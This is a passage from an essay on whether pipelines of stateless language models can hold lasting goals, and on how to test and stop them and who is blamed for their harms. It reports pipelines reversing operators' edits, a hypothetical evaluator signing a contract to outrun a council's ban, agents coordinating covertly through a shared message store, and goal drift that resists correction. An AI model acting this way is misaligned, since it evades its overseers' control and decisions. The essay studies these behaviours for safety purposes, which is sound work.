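The actor picks the second supplier. If the site has no room for steel yet, the two rewards swap, the critic's predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to the first supplier. A single agent that maximized reward would have made both choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match for every setting of the probabilities, so the one-agent model, which an earlier paper had proposed without an argument, is a valid abstraction. The proof also explains why the whole system appears to have an incentive to influence the state of the world even though a standard analysis finds no such incentive in either part.

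The result depends on the critic continuing to update its predictions. If it had stopped before the rewards changed, the actor would have stayed with the second supplier and had a 0.34 chance of reward when a 0.74 chance was available, so the system would no longer have been maximizing reward.

A shared goal isn't enough to make two components one agent either. Suppose each receives a payoff of 2 if both choose option B, 1 if both choose option A, and 0 if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick B for both. But if each component only makes its best response to the other's choice, they can also settle on A, because neither gains by switching alone. The pair is then not a collective agent in the simple sense, though it becomes one if each component chooses expecting the other to adapt. So a proposer and an evaluator with identical instructions might still not be one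 agent.

Collective agency can also come in degrees. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens, whose votes determined how much each country polluted. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, this method cut the error by 95.0% when payments gave citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and by 88.6% when the median vote won. When each country let a random citizen decide, the method did 9.3% worse than assuming no change. The citizens were the same in all three cases, so the difference came from how the countries turned votes into decisions.

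### Ruling a collective agent out

A safety engineer would often like to show that a set of components is *not* an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove one result of this kind. It assumes a valid abstraction in which every intervention on the simple model corresponds to some intervention on the detailed one, and it has two further conditions:

1. The simple model doesn't lump together different inputs to the group.
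2. Each member of the group follows a rule that stays the same whatever happens to the rules elsewhere.

If both conditions hold, the group is not a non-trivial agent. A non-trivial agent must sometimes respond differently to the same input in different settings, but a group whose members' rules never change must always respond to it in the same way. The first condition is needed because, if the simple model treated two inputs as one, the group could seem to change its response when only the mixture of inputs had changed.

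Once engineers have deployed the proposer and evaluator with fixed weights, the rule that turns each prompt into a plan doesn't change, so a group made up of those components alone would meet the second condition. But a single language model with fixed weights also meets it, even if the model is a very clever schemer, so meeting the condition isn't enough to reassure us about a pipeline. Someone worried about that model would reply that training shaped its rule, and that a different training environment would have produced a different one. If we count training among the things that can vary, the second condition is not met.

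Whether the result applies also depends on where we draw the group's boundary. If we include the site survey, and it reports how the site will respond to work, its contents change when those responses change. The second condition then fails again, and the result no longer applies. So we can sometimes prove that a pipeline is not an agent under one boundary, while the question stays open for the same pipeline under another. The extended mind debate was about where to draw such boundaries, which the mathematics takes as given.

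Jørgensen and colleagues call their result a first example and leave a fuller theory to future work. They suggest applying the framework to language models that coordinate through shared memory or a shared environment, as the models in a stateless pipeline do.

### What lasts when no component does

All of this assumes that there is something for the goal to belong to. One possibility is the thread of conversation memory that Chalmers proposes. He compares it to the shopping cart on a retail website. Many machines may take turns running the cart, but it keeps the customer's items and people still consider it real.

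The comparison suits a pipeline because a cart is a stored list that outlasts every program that reads it. It shows that something can persist without fixed hardware. Having a goal requires persistence, but it also requires something more, since a cart persists and has no goals.

Birch denies that a chatbot's user is talking to anyone who lasts through the conversation, and compares the user to a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. The doctors are still different people, however complete their notes on the patient are.

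Keeling and Street first reply that the doctors are a poor comparison, because doctors differ in ways that no notes record, while two running copies of a model are functional duplicates. If the second doctor had exactly the first one's memories and dispositions, it would be much less obvious that nothing had continued. They concede that this reply doesn't cover conversations that move between different models.

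Their main reply to Birch is that the character exists in the conversation, where the user and the model each keep predicting the other, rather than inside any model. Its mental states are real in Dennett's sense if they belong to the best compressed account of how the conversation goes. So the models can change as long as each new one can continue the character, much as one man after another takes over as the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*. They think a character can survive gradual change, but that a prompt that breaks a model's safeguards and suddenly transforms its behaviour may end one character and start another.

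They don't want every apparent mind to count. Their test case is a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict Roberta's next line from the queen's wish for order at court. He can predict it just as well by thinking about Roberta, who knows the character and wants the game to continue, and this explanation still works when somebody breaks character. So there are two minds at the table, not four. They interpret some early evidence as showing that a model has no unified psychology outside the chatbot's character, so they see no such player behind it. The user isn't inventing the character either, as the castaway in the film *Cast Away* invents a personality for his volleyball, because a chatbot replies, and two users who make the same wrong prediction will correct it in the same way.

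Keeling and Street assume Dennett's interpretivism for the sake of argument, so they show at most that characters have minds if it is right. Part of their evidence that psychological explanations predict best is that users tend to use them, but this may show only that such explanations come easily.

Keeling and Street's game of Dungeons and Dragons raises a problem for saying that a pipeline has a goal. The people who run the factory are a lot like Roberta in that game. If what they want, together with how the components work, predicts the plans as well as attributing a goal to the pipeline would, there is no reason to add another mind. The flood wall example has a further problem. Keeling and Street say that a character's mental states must build on one another, as when a scolding early in a conversation makes the character apologetic later. Monday's planning affects Tuesday's only through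 the section of wall it leaves standing, and the effect would have been the same if a contractor had donated that section. A pipeline that recorded its reasons each evening would have a stronger claim to having a goal.

### Four interventions

The causal account requires a model that still holds under interventions, and an engineer can try some of these on a real pipeline. Four of them distinguish between most of the explanations given so far.

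An investigator can erase the stored items and see whether the project continues. If it stops, it depended on them. If it continues, the half-finished work, the weights, or a file she missed was enough to keep it going. It is better to remove one item at a time than to erase everything at once, which would show little because a pipeline with no task will stop regardless of what it had been pursuing.

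Editing an item reveals more, because it tests how the pipeline uses the item. Suppose she changes "three cranes" to "four" in a file. The pipeline treats the line as a directive if it buys a crane, and as a record if it counts the cranes and changes the line back. It is more worrying if a pipeline reverses her edit to a directive, but before concluding that it is protecting a goal, she should look for a second directive that explains the reversal, as with the Kubernetes autoscaler.

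She can also replace a component with a different model. If the project continues through several such replacements, no single model's tendencies explain it, and it becomes more plausible that the goal belongs to something that outlasts the components. If the project changes, the old model was contributing part of the goal. The replacement must differ enough from the original, because two models from the same developer may share the tendency she is looking for, and the project would then continue for a reason unrelated to the files.

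Finally, she can disturb the world without changing the files. As with the flood wall, only a severe loss will distinguish state-driven persistence from a stored directive. She can also block the usual route to the goal. The pipeline's goal is flood protection if it finds another way to protect the town, and something narrower if it keeps trying to lay the seventh section.

The answers are most useful in combination. If a project continues after the loss of its files, a change of models and the demolition of everything built so far, the engineer has ruled out every ordinary explanation except a tendency that the old and new models share.

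### The cases compared

In the table, O means somebody observed the result, D means software documentation describes it, and I means it is an inference, which includes thought experiments and invented examples.

| Case | What persists | Record or directive | Who or what interprets it | Erase it | Edit it | Replace a component | Disturb the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto | Address in a notebook | Record | Otto | He still wants to go but is lost (I) | He walks to the wrong street (I) | A stranger with the notebook needn't want to go (I) | If the museum moves, he corrects the entry (I) |
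| Ship's team | Chart and bearing log | Records; orders are directives | Plotter and officers | The crew takes a new fix (I) | The crew catches nearly all wrong bearings (O) | Newcomers learn the job and the work continues (O) | The crew reorganizes when the gyrocompass fails (O) |
| Airliner | Target speed | Both | Pilots and autothrottle | The crew looks it up again (I) | The aircraft approaches too slowly (O) | A copilot resists a bad target that the autothrottle follows (O) | After a gust, speed returns to the target (I) |
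| Kubernetes cluster | Number of copies wanted | Directive | Controller | Nothing replaces lost copies (I) | The cluster moves to the new number (D) | A restarted controller carries on (D) | The controller replaces failed copies (D) |
| Slime mould | Trail | Record | The organism | Fewer escape a trap, but food still attracts them (O) | It avoids ground that researchers have marked (O) | Another slime mould avoids the same ground (I) | It heads for food in a new place (I) |
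| Trained cart | One bit | Both | Its learned rule | It may turn back, then resumes (I) | It makes a detour and delivers late (I) | A cart with the opposite code misreads the bit (I) | If it loses its load, it goes home and starts again (I) |
| Trading agent | Prompt and history | Prompt is a directive; history is a record that can act as one | Language model | Without the history of a temporary goal, most drift disappears (O) | Most models follow a reversed goal, but some don't (O) | Some models continue inherited drift and others don't (O) | If somebody sells its stocks, it buys more for the goal it is following (I) |
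| Flood wall, no order | Six sections | Neither | Evaluator | No file mentions the wall, so building continues (I) | A survey that omits the wall stops the work (I) | An evaluator that counts time drops the wall (I) | It finishes if two sections survive and gives up if none do (I) |
| Flood wall, written order | Order and six sections | Order is a directive | All components | Building continues (I) | An order against the wall stops it (I) | Any model that obeys orders continues (I) | It rebuilds from nothing (I) |

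No case includes observed results for all four interventions, and several observations only approximate the intervention. The slime mould researchers masked the trail by coating the ground instead of removing it. On the two flights, the "edit" was a typing mistake. The airliner's entry for replacement compares a pilot and a machine that were working at the same time.

Even so, the cases differ. The cluster and the wall with a written order follow an edited directive and recover from any loss, which is good evidence that a stored directive and the parts that act on it together function as a goal. The slime mould can have a goal without its trail, and for the trading agents it is probably a mistake to look for the goal in one place.

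None of the four interventions acts on the townspeople. If the order in the file expresses what they want, we would expect the same results in the table whether the goal is the town's or the pipeline's. Telling the two apart would require changing what the townspeople want without changing the file. Even if the pipeline then kept building, it might only be carrying out what they had wanted earlier, like the hotel's clerks after the owner's death.

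## What follows from attributing the goal, and what does not

The four interventions can't show whether the flood wall is the town's goal or the pipeline's. This often doesn't matter in practice, because an engineer who knows what keeps the work going can usually work out how to test and stop the pipeline without deciding whether anything in it has a goal. Whether to call it a goal matters more in general arguments about safety and in disputes about blame.

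### From the parts to the whole

A safety argument for stateless pipelines can't infer that the system has no lasting goal from the fact that no component has one. A Kubernetes controller retains nothing when it crashes, yet the cluster returns to three copies because the number remains in storage. Defining a goal as something that only a component with memory can have would make the conclusion true by definition, but not reassuring, since the pipeline would still build the wall.

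Researchers have proved that inferences from parts to wholes also fail for dangerous abilities. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, considers abilities that only a combination of other abilities makes possible. Suppose one agent can read a door code (*a*) and another can press the keys (*b*). Neither can open the door (*d*) alone. If cl(*X*) is everything that a set of abilities *X* makes possible, then

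cl({*a*}) = {*a*}, cl({*b*}) = {*b*}, cl({*a*, *b*}) = {*a*, *b*, *d*}

An inspector who checks each agent separately will never find *d*. Spera grants that the mathematics is old and that security specialists have studied such combinations for decades. He adds evidence that these combinations are common, having found joint requirements of this kind in 42.6% of the recorded tool-using runs he examined from two public benchmarks. His company has a provisional patent on a method for checking systems this way, but anyone can verify the counterexample by hand.

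*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no list of approved agents can be perfect. Suppose a regulator wants a list on which two agents both appear exactly when they are safe together. Planner 1 is safe with executor 2, so both must be on the list. Planner 2 is safe with executor 1, so they must be on it too. But planner 1 and executor 1 are now both on the list, and they are dangerous together. The regulator could leave planner 1 off, but that would also forbid its safe pairing with executor 2.

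Neither result is about lasting goals. For a lasting project, the missing premise concerns stored state. Stateless components can continue a project only because of the task statement, their own fixed tendencies or something else in the world state. If the task statement doesn't call for the project, the argument therefore needs two more premises:

- No component's fixed design favours the project.
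- Nothing else in the world state makes the components more likely to continue it.

If both are true, nothing is left to keep the pipeline working on the project. But the premise about the world state is false for almost any useful pipeline, because one that took no account of its own foundations would pour them again. Engineers would do better to defend a weaker claim, that the pipeline stops when its operators forbid the project, whatever earlier work it finds. If the task statement *g* forbids the project, then for every world state *s* that could arise,

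P(the next step continues the project | *s*, *g*) = 0

The flood-wall pipeline behaves this way when the operator writes an order against the wall. An operator needs to know whether the condition holds, and it can be stated without mentioning goals. But it is hard to establish because "every world state" includes states that no engineer has imagined. It also covers only the pipeline's own steps. If the pipeline has already signed a contract for the last four sections, the contractor may finish the wall after the pipeline has stopped.

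### Testing over many cycles

Suppose engineers test the flood wall's evaluator on single mornings with no sections standing. The best rival is worth 3 on 98% of mornings and 1 on the rest, so the evaluator chooses the wall only 2% of the time. Its choices are always correct by its own rule, so it passes. But the chance of going 100 mornings without building a first section is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Once that section exists, the pipeline will almost certainly finish the wall. The town will very probably end up with a wall, even though the evaluator rarely chose it in the test.

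Tools for explaining individual decisions have a similar limit. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, point out that researchers developed most of these tools for static models, while in systems that plan over many steps, a small early error can lead to a series of later ones. A tool that compares a model's inputs with its outputs might show that the evaluator chose the wall because the site description listed two sections, but not how those sections got into the description.

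A better test would run the whole pipeline in a simulated town for several hundred cycles, carrying the results of each into the next. Testers could start some runs with leftover work, cancel the project partway through, and count the wall sections built afterwards. They would also have to define a safe stop, since half a flood wall may send water towards houses that used to stay dry. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of methods for validating whole agent systems, covers 61 papers on safety and finds a recurring gap in specifying when a system should stop, wait or hand over to a person, in a way that still works when its goals are vague and it can see only part of the situation.

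The simulation should also include any route by which the components could affect one another, even one the designers never intended. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated through a shared message store (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the AI evaluation organization METR).

### Where to intervene

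If half-finished work keeps a project going, deleting the order for it won't stop the project. The operator can forbid the project, change the scoring rule or remove the work. Forbidding it is usually easiest. She could also leave the six sections of wall out of the site description, but the proposer might then plan a road through them.

If a stored directive keeps the project going, she should edit it and check for a second directive that might undo her edit. Erasing every file would be riskier, because one of them may hold the only record that the council has banned the wall. A stateless planner that finds six sections of wall and no record of the ban will build the seventh.

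A long history is harder to deal with, because changing the model may not be enough. Menon and colleagues had newer models take over trading from GPT-4o mini after it had been pursuing a temporary goal. GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to zero drift within ten rounds if the older model had pursued that goal for 16 rounds, but only GPT-5.1 did so after 32. The longer run added more text to the history and gave the older model more time to buy the wrong stocks, so the operator may need to clear the history and sell those stocks as well as change the model.

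A clearer directive helps some models keep to their goal. In a related test, Menon and colleagues compared a prompt that explicitly required the agent to use its whole budget, including stocks it already held, with one that omitted this requirement. GPT-5-mini had trouble keeping to the goal under the vaguer prompt but kept to it consistently under the explicit one. The other models improved slightly or stayed about the same, except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which drifted slightly more.

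If the project depends on a tendency in a model's weights, the operator should replace the model, preferably with one from a different developer. The operator will then need to retest the pipeline, because the new model may respond differently to the same task file.

She may not know at first which of these explanations is right. It makes sense to stop the executor and copy the files before changing anything, because a reset could destroy the evidence she needs.

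Calling the project a goal is most useful when the pipeline finds another route after an operator blocks the first. Adding more obstacles would then be a poor remedy, and the operator should change what the pipeline is aiming for instead. But the operator can learn whether the pipeline will find another route by blocking one and watching, without a theory of what goals are.

### Whom people blame

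The word "goal" might matter more for judgments of blame, since people often judge an action by what someone was trying to do. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on how people in the UK and US judge harm involving AI. Participants read about a fictional AI system that stole money from bank accounts after talking to a user. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on questions including how much it caused the losses and how much it was to blame.

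One experiment, with about 50 people in each group, varied who chose the goal. When Brown told the AI to rob the bank, blame averaged 87 for him and 47 for the AI. When he asked only for money and the AI chose theft, blame averaged 74 for the AI and 50 for Brown. In a third version, the AI also chose the goal, because it wanted money to increase its influence, and the averages barely changed, at 73 for the AI and 49 for Brown. Participants' blame therefore depended much more on who had chosen the crime than on whether the AI had a goal of its own.

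The experiment closest to a pipeline split the AI into two parts. A language model interpreted Brown's request and worked out the steps, and an "agentic tool" obtained customers' login details and transferred the money. Carro and Lagnado recruited 160 people and gave about half of them a story in which Brown ordered the theft, and the rest one in which he asked only for money. The average ratings were:

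| | Cause, theft ordered | Blame, theft ordered | Cause, only money requested | Blame, only money requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 88.7 | 92.9 | 25.0 | 28.2 |
| Language model | 51.8 | 48.1 | 68.7 | 69.9 |
| Agentic tool | 56.7 | 49.7 | 78.4 | 79.3 |

The differences between the model and the tool were statistically significant only when Brown had asked just for money. In that story, people blamed the tool, which moved the money, more than the model, which told it to hack the accounts. Their blame would be a poor guide to repairs, since an engineer who replaced the tool would still have a model that plans thefts.

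Brown's rating as a cause was 25 here, compared with 51 in the earlier experiment, where the AI was a single system. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over the AI's parts and leave less for the human, even though nobody asked them to divide a fixed total. But the two figures come from different people who read different stories. The earlier story mentioned that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign, which may have made him look worse. In another experiment, 50 people read a story with a single AI and no campaign, and Brown averaged 42. That comparison gives a drop of 17 points instead of 26.

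The evidence is weaker that splitting the AI made it seem less of a cause. Carro and Lagnado compare 79.5 for the whole AI with 68.7 for the language model alone, but the figure for the tool is 78.4, almost the same as for the whole AI.

They also tested stories with a developer who had failed to do adequate safety tests. When Brown had asked only for money, the developer averaged 82 for blame, the AI 68 and Brown 36. Brown was blamed less than in the comparable story without a developer, even though in the developer story he had also gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. So people may shift blame from one human to another while still blaming the AI about as much.

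### Shielding the operators or leaving nobody answerable

If people say that the pipeline wanted the wall, those who chose and ran the pipeline may escape blame. *Operational Agency* (2026) raises the general worry that an AI system's independence "veils" the human choices behind it, while the system can't bear responsibility because it isn't a legal person.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, found some evidence for this. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each and divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed an AI system and the AI itself. Of the 190 whose answers to both cases passed a comprehension check, 36% gave the AI some of the fault at least once. One juror assigned 65% of the fault to an AI that had deleted a business's data, and no separate blame to the company "since it wasn't directly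 involved in the deletion".

The researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had first given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Moving the AI's share to the company would give the victim, company and user 10, 55 and 35, while scaling up their shares in proportion would give them about 12, 47 and 41. One of the three jurors changed to 25, 30 and 45, lowering the company's share despite having the AI's 15 points to reassign.

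In 71 of the 97 cases where jurors had blamed the AI, the company took over less than the AI's full share, and the victim or user ended up with more fault. Proportional scaling explains much of this, but in 26 of 95 cases the victim or user received more blame than scaling alone would give them. That is enough to matter in court, where a victim's share of the fault can reduce their compensation.

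The opposite worry is that blaming the parts will leave nobody to answer for the result. Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains his argument, manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but they can't foresee everything an autonomous machine will do, so society must either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for some of its actions. Dividing the machine into agents makes this worse, according to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026). A coordinating agent is nominally in charge but can't see much of the others' reasoning, and the agents that act lack the wider context. The nearest human operator may then take the blame for a failure she couldn't have prevented.

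*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a "mirage" that appears when people credit a machine with partial agency. On this view, designers answer for the architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use it, and operators for checking what the machine does. This seems right about who should have to explain what happened, but there may be nobody to blame if an engineer chose a sensible scoring rule, an operator left two sections standing after an honest test, and neither could have foreseen the result. *AUDITA* (2026) notes that the gap can be divided into four: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Even if nobody is culpable for this wall, the town can still explain publicly how it came about and make somebody responsible for preventing another.

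Compensation doesn't depend on identifying a culprit either. Nguyen and colleagues describe two legal models that would make a company bear its AI's entire share of responsibility, though they don't fully commit to that outcome. The first is employer liability, where an employer is liable for an employee's share of the fault. The second is strict product liability, where a producer can owe damages without having been negligent, partly because it can insure against the risk and spread the cost. Neither model requires proof that the AI had a goal.

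On this evidence, there is a real danger of shielding the operators from blame, but denying that pipelines have goals wouldn't remove it. Jurors can blame an AI without calling its project a goal, and people can say that a company intended something while still holding its directors liable. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also compares the problem to assigning responsibility within a corporation, but warns that a chain of responsibility among many AI agents may not end at a single party. The people who deploy a pipeline can reduce that difficulty by deciding beforehand who may cancel a project, who checks what earlier cycles left behind, and who pays if something goes wrong.

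### Guarding, experience and moral status

A pipeline with a goal won't necessarily defend it, and the Kubernetes cluster doesn't. In the trading experiments, GPT-5.1 kept to its goal despite pressure and a misleading history, yet switched when the researchers rewrote its instructions. But they made that change without warning, so the model had no chance to prevent it. Menon and colleagues warn that agents which resist drift may also be harder to correct.

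Someone who denies that the pipeline had the wall as a goal still has to worry about the contract, because the evaluator used only its scoring rule when it favoured the contract to get ahead of the council's ban. To find out whether a pipeline might do the same, an engineer should check whether it takes its operators' future decisions into account when it scores plans.

A pipeline might plausibly have a goal by Dennett's standard or the causal definition, and neither requires consciousness, in the sense of there being something it is like to be the pipeline. If only a conscious being can really have goals, then erasing files and swapping models would not be enough to show that a pipeline has one. Showing that one component is conscious would not be enough either, because if a language model had experiences during a call, they might belong only to that call.

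The jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues also seem to have separated blame from experience. The fault they assigned to the AI was at most weakly associated with how much capacity for pain and pleasure they saw in the AI systems they used themselves (correlation 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero). Two-thirds rated that capacity at zero. This is evidence about how people judge AI systems, not about what those systems feel.

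Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that we can wrong it. If moral status depends on being able to suffer or enjoy things, then a pipeline's goal doesn't establish it, for the reasons just given. Some philosophers think having desires could be enough without any feelings. On that view, attributing a goal is more relevant, but the goal would have to be of the right kind. The Kubernetes cluster has a goal in a thin sense, but hardly anyone would say an engineer wrongs it by switching off a server.
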